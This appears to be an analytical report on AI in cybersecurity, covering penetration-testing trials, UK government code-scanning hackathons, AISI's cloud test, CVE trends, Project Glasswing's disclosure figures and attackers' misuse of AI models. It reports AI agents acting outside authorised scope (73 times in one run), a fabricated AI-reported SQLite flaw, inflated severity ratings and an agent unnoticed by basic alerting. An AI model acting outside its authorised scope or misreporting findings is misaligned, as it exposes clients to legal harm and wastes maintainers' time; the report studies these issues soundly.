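A trial with experienced people suggests that the user still mattered on a harder network. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience, paired them by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. The agent was again Claude Code, but running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised work. Each participant had eight hours to test a network with a public-facing zone and three isolated internal zones. A firewall protected the web applications.

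| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for verified findings | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of verified findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None in one run |
| Testers who acted outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both the higher score and more findings, though the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The share of testers who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a rough 95 percent interval, ignoring the matching, of 24 to 76 points. The trial had only a quarter as many participants as RAND's, but the effect was large enough to detect. Model fees were roughly $7.50 per tester, about 5 percent of what each tester was paid.

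The agent alone found more flaws than the average tester with AI but did not get inside. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that people and AI can go further together than either can alone. A single run is weak evidence for that, because even an agent that could get inside as often as the testers who used it would fail 35 percent of the time.

The logs are stronger evidence. Of the 13 testers who got inside with AI, 12 entered through the same web application, while the agent working alone spent its time on a different one. Some testers redirected the agent after it stalled. Others helped in ways that a novice could probably copy. One asked the agent to keep looking after it reported that it was out of options, and it then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. But a third noticed that an exploit was taking suspiciously long, which requires experience.

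AI use also had drawbacks that the average score doesn't reflect. Testers with AI took 505 actions outside the authorised scope, compared with 8 by those without, though four people accounted for most of the 505. A professional who strays onto a client's other systems could break the contract or the law. Criminals have no authorised scope, but scanning extra networks gives defenders more opportunities to notice them. Testers with AI also submitted 411 possible findings for experts to check, about three times the 139 from the other group. The experts rejected fairly similar shares, about 26 percent with AI and 19 percent without.

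### A trial with defenders

RAND's trial and retest measured only attackers' gains, but AI can also help defenders. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, tested one of the company's AI agents on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that AI was involved.

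Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they look only at emails the agent has marked as malicious and that the agent is always right, as it was on the original sample of 93 emails. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17 percent from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent's missed attacks are therefore especially important, because analysts would not read those emails.

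To test whether analysts would catch such misses, Bono marked some malicious emails as safe. Analysts who saw the false verdicts missed 46 percent of these emails, compared with 17 percent for analysts without AI. Bono takes this as support for closing such cases automatically, since people mostly agree with the agent anyway. But those analysts still caught 54 percent of the emails, and automatic closure would catch none. Whether the time saved is worth the missed attacks depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage one malicious email can do.

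## Defenders' trials on real code and live systems

The analysts in Bono's experiment sorted a prepared set of emails. During 2026, several organisations ran frontier models on their own code and networks, where the flaws were real and would have to be fixed. The UK government published two of the best-documented cases, including the token costs. Neither case had a control group, so they are better evidence of where defenders spend their effort than of how much AI helps.

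### The UK government's hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly in-person hackathons in which nine public organisations used AI to search government code for unknown flaws. The Centre is a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the science and technology department. Over a month, participants spent £13,000 on tokens and recorded 407 findings. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and the Centre saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

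The teams scanned only public code. UK departments publish new source code by default, after extensive checks, so teams could send it to model providers with little further review. A company with private code would first have to settle what a provider may do with it. The Centre planned to include closed code in a second phase.

Teams got access to the models and built their own tools, and the organisers reviewed what had worked each week. One team ran every repository (a project's store of code) through six AI stages, each of which read and challenged the previous stage's work. In one case, this process downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line of the results, confirmed that each weakness was exposed and removed false positives before escalating anything.

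Another team first ran ordinary scanners, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time. It merged their output into a ranked list and gave that to a model as leads to investigate in the source code. Another model stage looked for ways an attacker could combine separate weaknesses, and a final one checked whether the findings were valid. Elsewhere, a department condensed an audit of hundreds of its services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that different staff would examine every repository the same way.

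The Centre concluded from this that structure mattered more than the choice of model. Small, tightly defined tasks let teams cover more code while limiting false positives and invented flaws, whereas loosely defined runs used tokens on unimportant targets. GitHub's security researchers arrived at a similar design, with an agent that follows a series of defined steps instead of one large prompt, according to The Daily Star's *GitHub AI agent finds over 80 security flaws in open source code*.

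The Centre's conclusion is plausible, but the Centre didn't publish results by team or by model, and a team with a good workflow may have done well because it had better engineers. The Centre also drew on earlier AISI research, which found that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code. Older or much smaller models might not perform as well.

If the conclusion holds, a structured workflow also lets a team replace a model it loses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* noted in June that the US order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had left the hackathons' future unclear. A department that used a model as one component among several would have had less to rebuild than one that relied on it for the whole job.

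### What 407 findings amount to

The Centre doesn't say how many of the 407 findings its staff confirmed as exploitable, and some were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered with other controls. Even a real flaw in public code may pose little danger to the service that runs it. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, the government's guidance on publishing code, attributes the risk in live services mostly to their design, deployment, configuration and access control.

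The later totals are just as hard to interpret. In October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories belonging to 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The Cabinet Office called them "potential" vulnerabilities in a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The release also linked to the hackathon case study, so the 407 findings are probably part of the total. Chapman (2026) reported in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that by December the government had not broken the figure down by severity or department.

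These totals also don't show how much the models missed. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws. Two days later, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the security company ControlPlane had found leaked credentials and other weaknesses, possibly as part of the same work. The models didn't necessarily overlook these flaws, which may have been in repositories that the pilots never scanned. But the reports do show that a long list of findings doesn't mean the code is now clean.

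Because there was no control group, it's unclear how many of the flaws ordinary methods would have caught. The team that started with scanners could have estimated this by counting how many of its confirmed findings the scanners had already listed. The Centre reports that models traced vulnerabilities from one service to another, which it says traditional scanners can't do, so AI probably added something.

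The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an existing government monitoring service had cut the median time to fix critical weaknesses in public-sector web domains from about 50 days to eight, and other flaws from 53 days to 32. The hackathon case study gives no repair times to compare with these, so it doesn't show whether departments fix AI-found flaws any faster.

The organisations also chose to take part and to publish their results. Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, relaying a Reuters report, describes a similar audit by the US government's cyber defence agency. Sources said the audit had found a large number of flaws, but the agency had not disclosed how serious they were or which parts of government the audit covered. An organisation whose trial produced mostly useless findings has even less reason to publicise it, so the published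 cases probably make these tools look easier to use than they are.

### Tokens and staff time

Each hackathon finding cost about £32 in tokens (£13,000 ÷ 407). If checking one took two hours and a specialist's time cost £60 an hour, checking all 407 would cost about £48,800, nearly four times as much as the tokens. The two hours are a guess, but at £60 an hour, checking costs more than the tokens once the average check takes longer than about 32 minutes. If people also had to read and reject one false report for every finding they kept, the cost of checking would double to about £97,700.

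This figure excludes the repairs and the time people spent at the events. If each of the nine organisations had sent three people for four eight-hour days, attendance would have cost another £51,800 at the same rate.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them, and that weak review shifts the work to already stretched security teams. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says the limits are now validation, maintainers' capacity and the absorption of patches, rather than discovery. As a result, backlogs build up after disclosure.

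Private companies describe the same burden. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, tried Mythos on its own platform as a participant in Project Glasswing. It saw the trial as only the start and thought the larger job was building a way to validate findings in bulk, get them to the right engineers and check that each fix had worked.

Much of this integration work only has to be done once. The department that turned its audit into reusable instructions can apply them to the next repository with little extra work, but every scan produces new reports to check. Chapman reports that the government has set aside another £24 million to extend the programme to more systems. That is about 1,800 times the hackathons' token bill, so tokens are unlikely to be the main expense unless the scanning grows enormously.

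### AISI's test of its own platform

In a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI used several frontier models to look for security mistakes in the cloud platform its researchers work on. The target was a staging copy, separate from the live platform and holding no real data, but similar enough that the findings applied to both. The engineers assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, so the exercise tested what an intruder or a dishonest employee could do once inside.

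AISI tried three approaches, in order of the human effort needed to begin:

- Code review: staff pointed a commercial coding agent at the platform's private source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer.
- Automated probing: an autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. AISI had to build this test first.
- Supervised red-teaming: a security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand.

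Code review was the quickest to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than their ratings suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose, and others described problems that another part of the code already handled, which the model hadn't checked. Only the engineers who knew the platform best could tell which reports mattered, and they had the least time to spare.

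AISI doesn't report hours, but a hypothetical example shows how the method that is quicker to set up can take longer overall. If code review takes one hour to set up and produces 60 reports that each need an hour of checking, it takes 61 hours in total. If automated probing takes 20 hours to set up and produces five reports that each need two hours of checking, it takes 30. A second round with as many new reports would add only checking time, bringing the totals to 121 and 40 hours.

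Automated probing probably produces fewer false alarms than source code review because the agent has to carry out the attack. Reading a file that should be off limits, for example, demonstrates the flaw, while a code reviewer can only argue that it exists. But the organisation needs a realistic copy of its system, or has to let an agent attack the real one.

Both approaches that used the running platform found the exercise's most serious problem, a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used under £1,000 in tokens. At £60 an hour, a single engineer working full time for the two weeks would have cost over four times as much, and AISI drew on its engineering, security and cyber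 teams.

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform, so the exercise also tested those. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced product, which combined scans of the cloud environment with sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organisation with only the basic product might not have discovered such an attack until after it had caused damage.

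AISI has unusually skilled staff, and a small company may have nobody who can judge whether a "critical" report is real. AISI still thinks almost any recent model is likely to give defenders something useful, because every model it tried found problems worth fixing. A company that tries this should probably limit its first scan to a few important systems, so that it has time to check the reports.

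### AI agents and professional testers

The best evidence comparing AI agents with people is slightly older. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours of active testing. The Stanford-led team also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks their reports before submitting them.

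The researchers scored each vulnerability for technical difficulty and for severity, with extra weight for critical flaws. A version of ARTEMIS that used models from several companies came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only GPT-5 beat five. The mixed version also came second on severity alone, so its rank doesn't depend on how the researchers scored difficulty.

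The 82 percent validity rate and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's abstract come from different versions of the system. The version with 82 percent valid submissions cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that the researchers estimated for a professional from average US pay. Only 55 percent of the $18 version's submissions were valid.

| | Professionals, average of ten | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only |
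|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities submitted | 7.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Valid submissions | 6.9 (97%) | 9 (82%) | 6 (55%) |
| Total score | 61.2 | 95.2 | 53.2 |
| Cost per hour | about $60 | $59 | $18 |
| Cost per valid finding, over ten hours | $87 | $66 | $30 |
| The same, with two hours' checking per submission at $60 an hour | $210 | $212 | $250 |

The GPT-5 version is the cheapest of the three per valid finding when only labour and model fees are counted. It becomes the most expensive if the client also pays someone to spend two hours checking each submission, because nearly half of that time goes on false reports. The two hours are again an assumption. If checking were quick, the GPT-5 version would still be the cheapest, so the choice between an agent and a person depends heavily on how long it takes to recognise a false report.

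Supervision costs money too. A researcher watched every agent session in real time, ready to stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. At $60 an hour, one full-time observer would raise the hourly cost to $119 for the mixed version and $78 for the GPT-5 version. No agent went outside the permitted scope, so an organisation might reasonably let one person watch several agents at once. But the testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues often strayed out of scope when they used AI, which is a reason to keep some supervision.

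Agents and people missed different things. ARTEMIS could follow many leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents, while one of the best human testers noted a promising server and never returned to it. But strong testers were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through one. Working through text commands did help it get into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page.

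When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could evidently carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising what was worth attacking. This agrees with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's view that the best findings still depended on human experts to break down the problem and see the wider context.

The professionals together found 49 different valid vulnerabilities, and the best individual found 13. Most were found by only one or two people. An organisation that hires one tester should therefore expect that tester to miss most of the vulnerabilities.

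### Whether structure matters more than the model

The study tests the Centre's conclusion better than the hackathons do, because it ran the same model in different scaffolds. On a large network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. On Cybench's short challenges, its success rates in ARTEMIS and CyAgent were close, at 48.6 and 45.9 percent. The scaffold mattered much more on the network, where an agent has to keep track of many leads for hours, than on short, self-contained tasks. Two other agents refused the network task and a third stalled early, so none of the three found anything.

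The model also mattered. ARTEMIS scored 95.2 with the mixed models and 53.2 with GPT-5 alone. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the models, but they ran each version only once on the network, so luck may account for part of it. AISI found something similar in its cloud exercise, where every model produced useful findings but only the most capable ones chained several flaws together. The Centre's advice therefore seems sound for scanning code, where a good workflow can make up for a slightly weaker model. For long attacks on a running system, a defender has reason to pay for both a good workflow and a stronger model.

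The conditions on the university's network were also easier than in a real attack. The IT team knew about the test and approved suspicious actions it would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and people might have gained more than agents from the extra time. Most of the other agents stopped early, some in under 20 minutes. Ten professionals were too few to test whether the differences were statistically significant. Part of the funding was an unrestricted gift from OpenAI, whose model did worse in ARTEMIS than the mixture.

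### Comparisons since then

The models in the study date from 2025, and today's would very likely do better. But direct comparisons with people are still uncommon. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents, found them in 12 percent of studies.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) comes closest to a successor. Its agent, PentestGPT v2, used Claude Opus 4.1 in a live Hack The Box competition with 13 newly released machines that had no published solutions. The agent broke into ten of them and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The ten included all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the most difficult category.

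The agent's perfect score on easy and medium machines is better evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems without a memorised answer than that it is ready for typical company networks. The paper goes too far in treating the score as a sign of that readiness, because these machines share the limits of other staged challenges, and false reports on them don't waste anyone's time.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that existing benchmarks give buyers little guidance on which testing agent will do best against real targets. They instead score the vulnerabilities an agent reports against a list of known ones, which the testers keep up to date, and also measure efficiency. They run each agent several times and count its findings cumulatively. That would help a defender decide whether to buy a better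 agent or run the present one again, a question that a single run leaves open.

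## Records of flaws reported, fixed and exploited

Better AI agents find more flaws, but this protects users only after developers fix the software and users install the fix. Public records, which cover parts of this process, show that developers are struggling to fix flaws as fast as they are found. The records contain very little information about AI's role in finding or exploiting those flaws.

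### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a suspected flaw first checks that it is real, then usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers. Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainers get a set period, often 90 days, to release a patch before the finder publishes the details. Around that time, an authorised organisation gives the flaw an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the public catalogue that security teams consult. Every organisation that runs the software then has to test and install the patch.

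Different people bear the burden of finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the patch. The finder pays for tokens and checking. Maintainers, many of them volunteers on open-source projects, confirm the report and write the fix. Users test and install the patch and deal with any outage it causes. AI has mainly cut the finder's costs, and every extra report adds work for maintainers and users.

If a project's maintainers can repair 20 flaws a month and reports rise from 20 a month to 100, the backlog grows by 80 a month. The extra reports help only if the maintainers can identify the more dangerous flaws and repair them first, or if the finder supplies a patch that shortens the work.

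Users then have to install the patches, and many don't. Tenable's *key findings from the verizon dbir 2026* reports Verizon's finding that organisations fix only 26 percent of the flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which the US cyber defence agency CISA keeps. Attackers have already used every flaw on that list, so organisations have more reason to fix them than almost any other flaws.

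### Twice as many records in a year

Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reported in mid-November that the year's new records of security flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, a US company that sells vulnerability data. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a separate count from the website CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 records for 2026 by 14 November and 48,150 for all of 2025.

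A few of these records describe flaws that don't exist. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a record of an AI-invented flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The record had the highest possible severity score, and CISA and two other public bodies repeated it. SQLite's creator had to press for the record to be withdrawn.

The number of flaws Microsoft patches each month has also grown. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites counts by Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Microsoft averaged about 100 flaws a month before June, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Microsoft bundles its fixes into updates, so customers don't have to install 1,415 separate patches.

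VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4 percent of the number of new records, and KIberblick gives about the same share for November. If the share stays at 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws would rise in proportion to the number of new records, from about 670 for 48,150 records to 1,400 for 100,000.

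Over a longer period, though, the share of recorded flaws that were exploited has fallen from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025. If about half of that year's records appeared by the end of June, that was roughly 460 exploited flaws. On that estimate, the number of exploited flaws rose by only about 8 percent in a year, while the number of records rose by nearly half.

Other counts show faster growth in exploitation. Talos found that additions to CISA's list rose 37 percent in a year, while published records rose 105 percent. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025.

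Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counts published and exploited flaws separately and does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which can lower that share by adding records without changing what attackers do. The share would also mix flaws of different ages, since some exploited flaws became public in earlier years and attackers have had little time to use the newest.

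### AI's part in discovery and exploitation

A CVE record doesn't have to name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can count AI's discoveries directly. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of this year's flaws with AI's help. But its study of the first half of the year attributed only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, about 3 percent of the period's records, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

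Attackers exploited 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the overall rate. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the study, concludes that for now AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The comparison only weakly supports his conclusion, because it covers only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

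Lists of exploited flaws also don't show whether the attackers used AI. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published patches and announcements into exploits more quickly, and may find this easier than discovering new flaws.

### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

Many Glasswing partners search their own software and repair it privately, so outsiders can't count their results. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software it searches itself. As Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard, six outside security firms reproduce some of the findings, assess them and write reports for the maintainers. Other findings go straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. On 2 November, after a year of searching, the totals were:

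| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the firms' check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. The firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and more than 4,100 of the findings they confirmed had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some of those findings repeat known issues, but Anthropic says it has yet to report many real flaws because it lacks the capacity.

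The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the others, because Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that seem most serious. The confirmed flaws include some that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical of the results. It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later check that the published details match the original. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the findings. Anthropic had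 not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

On Anthropic's dashboard, the share is 12 percent, or 629 of 5,087. The dashboard counts any patch that maintainers release after a report, whether or not they reply, and the ledger's labels seem to lag behind it. Garrity's claim in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that fixes have stalled holds only for the ledger. Garrity found 202 flaws marked fixed in the ledger in September, when the dashboard had 421 patched. Over the next two months or so, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

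Many of the reports were also recent. The ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, so many maintainers probably still had time left before their deadlines. But fixes for older reports were slow too. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws from that group, about 60 percent of the group would have had no known patch after more than five months. The share could be somewhat lower if Anthropic has since reclassified some of those reports as duplicates.

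Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. This doesn't support VulnCheck's reading of the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. Duplicate findings are hardly better for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them, so some projects may have been told about the same flaw twice. Garrity's September count is better evidence of rediscovery, since it includes 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

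In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without details. He also found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches. The ledger partly addresses the first complaint, since Anthropic can't alter a finding unnoticed after listing its fingerprint. But a fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and Anthropic publishes the details only when the disclosure period ends.

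### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that, in May, hours of checking reduced five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. In November, Stenberg gave the status of 34 of 45 later reports from Anthropic. He had assessed 25 of the 34, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

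VulnCheck attributes the later reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that projects can sign up to receive reports that no human has reviewed. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. The lack of review may explain much of the difference between Stenberg's results and the outside firms' 94.2 percent. Mythos had also scanned curl earlier, so fewer real flaws may have remained.

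Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) nevertheless describes a general improvement in bug reports, from "mostly slop" to high quality, and links to a Linux kernel mailing list message as an example. It connects this improvement to scores on CyberGym, which rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. But models on CyberGym are given a description of each flaw in advance, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model's own reports are wrong.

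Exaggerated severity ratings add to maintainers' work. KIberblick relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Ratings that put nine in ten findings in the top categories don't give maintainers a reliable way to choose what to fix first.

On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and began requiring people to post them publicly. It did so because of a wave of reports that AI tools had contributed heavily to. More than 90 percent of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity, so the change moves most of the work into the open, where more people can help. It also lets attackers read about these flaws before a fix exists.

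The site KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project, which checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, whose maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These are the site's own figures, and those maintainers may have had more time to spare than curl's. Still, the figures suggest that maintainers will fix flaws found with AI when the finder has verified them first.

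### Shorter deadlines

A week after VulnCheck's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for fixes. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 if the severity is high or critical, and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes, and that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

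The case for shorter deadlines depends on how common rediscovery is. If the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 2 percent a month, it is about 6 percent over three months, so keeping the flaw secret protects users fairly well. At 20 percent a month, the chance over three months is 49 percent, and waiting is much more dangerous. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no rate.

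When some serious flaws passed the earlier 90-day limit, Anthropic didn't publish them and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers who couldn't finish in 90 days will find the new 30-day deadline even harder to meet, and Anthropic may then publish details of flaws that have no patch. To reduce the burden, it plans to send a patch or mitigation with each report where it can, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

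### A passing surge or a lasting backlog

Talos expects the surge in records to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the heavy work of fixing flaws in 2026 will leave software safer. Microsoft's patches are consistent with this, since each update removes hundreds of flaws from the machines that install it. But developers keep writing code that can contain new flaws, and a stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so each new generation of models could bring another surge.

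The figures for open-source software point more towards a backlog. In early November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports had no known patch, about three times as many as in May. Between those months, maintainers released around 100 patches a month. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even with no new reports, although maintainers will dismiss some reports as false.

Unfixed flaws become more dangerous once attackers can read about them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a large batch of records of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, on 8 November. Within 24 hours, attackers began exploiting five of the flaws on decoy copies of the software that VulnCheck had set up. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, six of them new. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became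 public that month, so attackers did not attack most of them, at least on the decoys. None of the eight was on CISA's list, so a clinic that patched only listed flaws would have missed them all.

Researchers disagree about how quickly attackers usually exploit flaws. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent. By contrast, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much faster pace in data from the security company Rapid7. The two companies are probably counting different sets of flaws.

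The surge seems most likely to leave software safer where one company writes the fixes and updates its customers' software automatically. A lasting backlog is more likely for code that volunteers maintain and other products build on, unless those who find flaws do more of the checking and repair.

Most organisations run both kinds of software and can't patch everything at once. In June, CISA told US federal agencies to set their patching deadlines by risk. Each deadline depends on whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in.

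## Observed use of AI by attackers

Records of exploited flaws rarely show whether the attacker used AI. Evidence of AI use comes mainly from AI companies, which monitor their own customers, and from security firms, which investigate break-ins and sometimes find attackers' servers. Both sources depend on someone noticing the attacker, so they are better evidence of how AI helped particular attackers than of how common such attacks are.

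### What each source can see

An AI company can read an attacker's requests and see the commands an agent ran, so it knows more than anyone else about the AI's part in an attack. But it can't see what attackers do after they switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity rarely stays on one platform and that attackers may use different models at different points. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company. Companies can also miss attackers whose requests look like ordinary security work.

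Security firms can fill some of these gaps. In June 2026, Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held operators' logs and victims' source code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, together to attack financial firms and government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. Anthropic could have seen only the part of that work that used its own model. But security firms are more likely to find the servers of careless attackers, and because they sell protection, they benefit when customers worry about AI.

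Victims and incident responders can see what an intruder did to a network, but a command often looks the same whether a person or an AI agent chose it. Police may learn more from a suspect's computer, if they can identify a suspect.

The number of cases an AI provider reports can also change when the number of attackers doesn't. Suppose 500 attackers use a monitored AI service and another 500 run their own models. If the provider catches 40 percent of the attackers on its service, it reports 200 cases. If it catches 60 percent the next year, it reports 300, a 50 percent rise with no change in the number of attackers. If it still catches 40 percent but 200 of its attackers have moved to open-weight models, it reports 120, and misuse seems to have fallen.

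### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the largest published set of misuse cases from one AI company: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify what the users did. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Verizon's 2026 breach report included an earlier version of the analysis, covering 793 attackers over 11 months.

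| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
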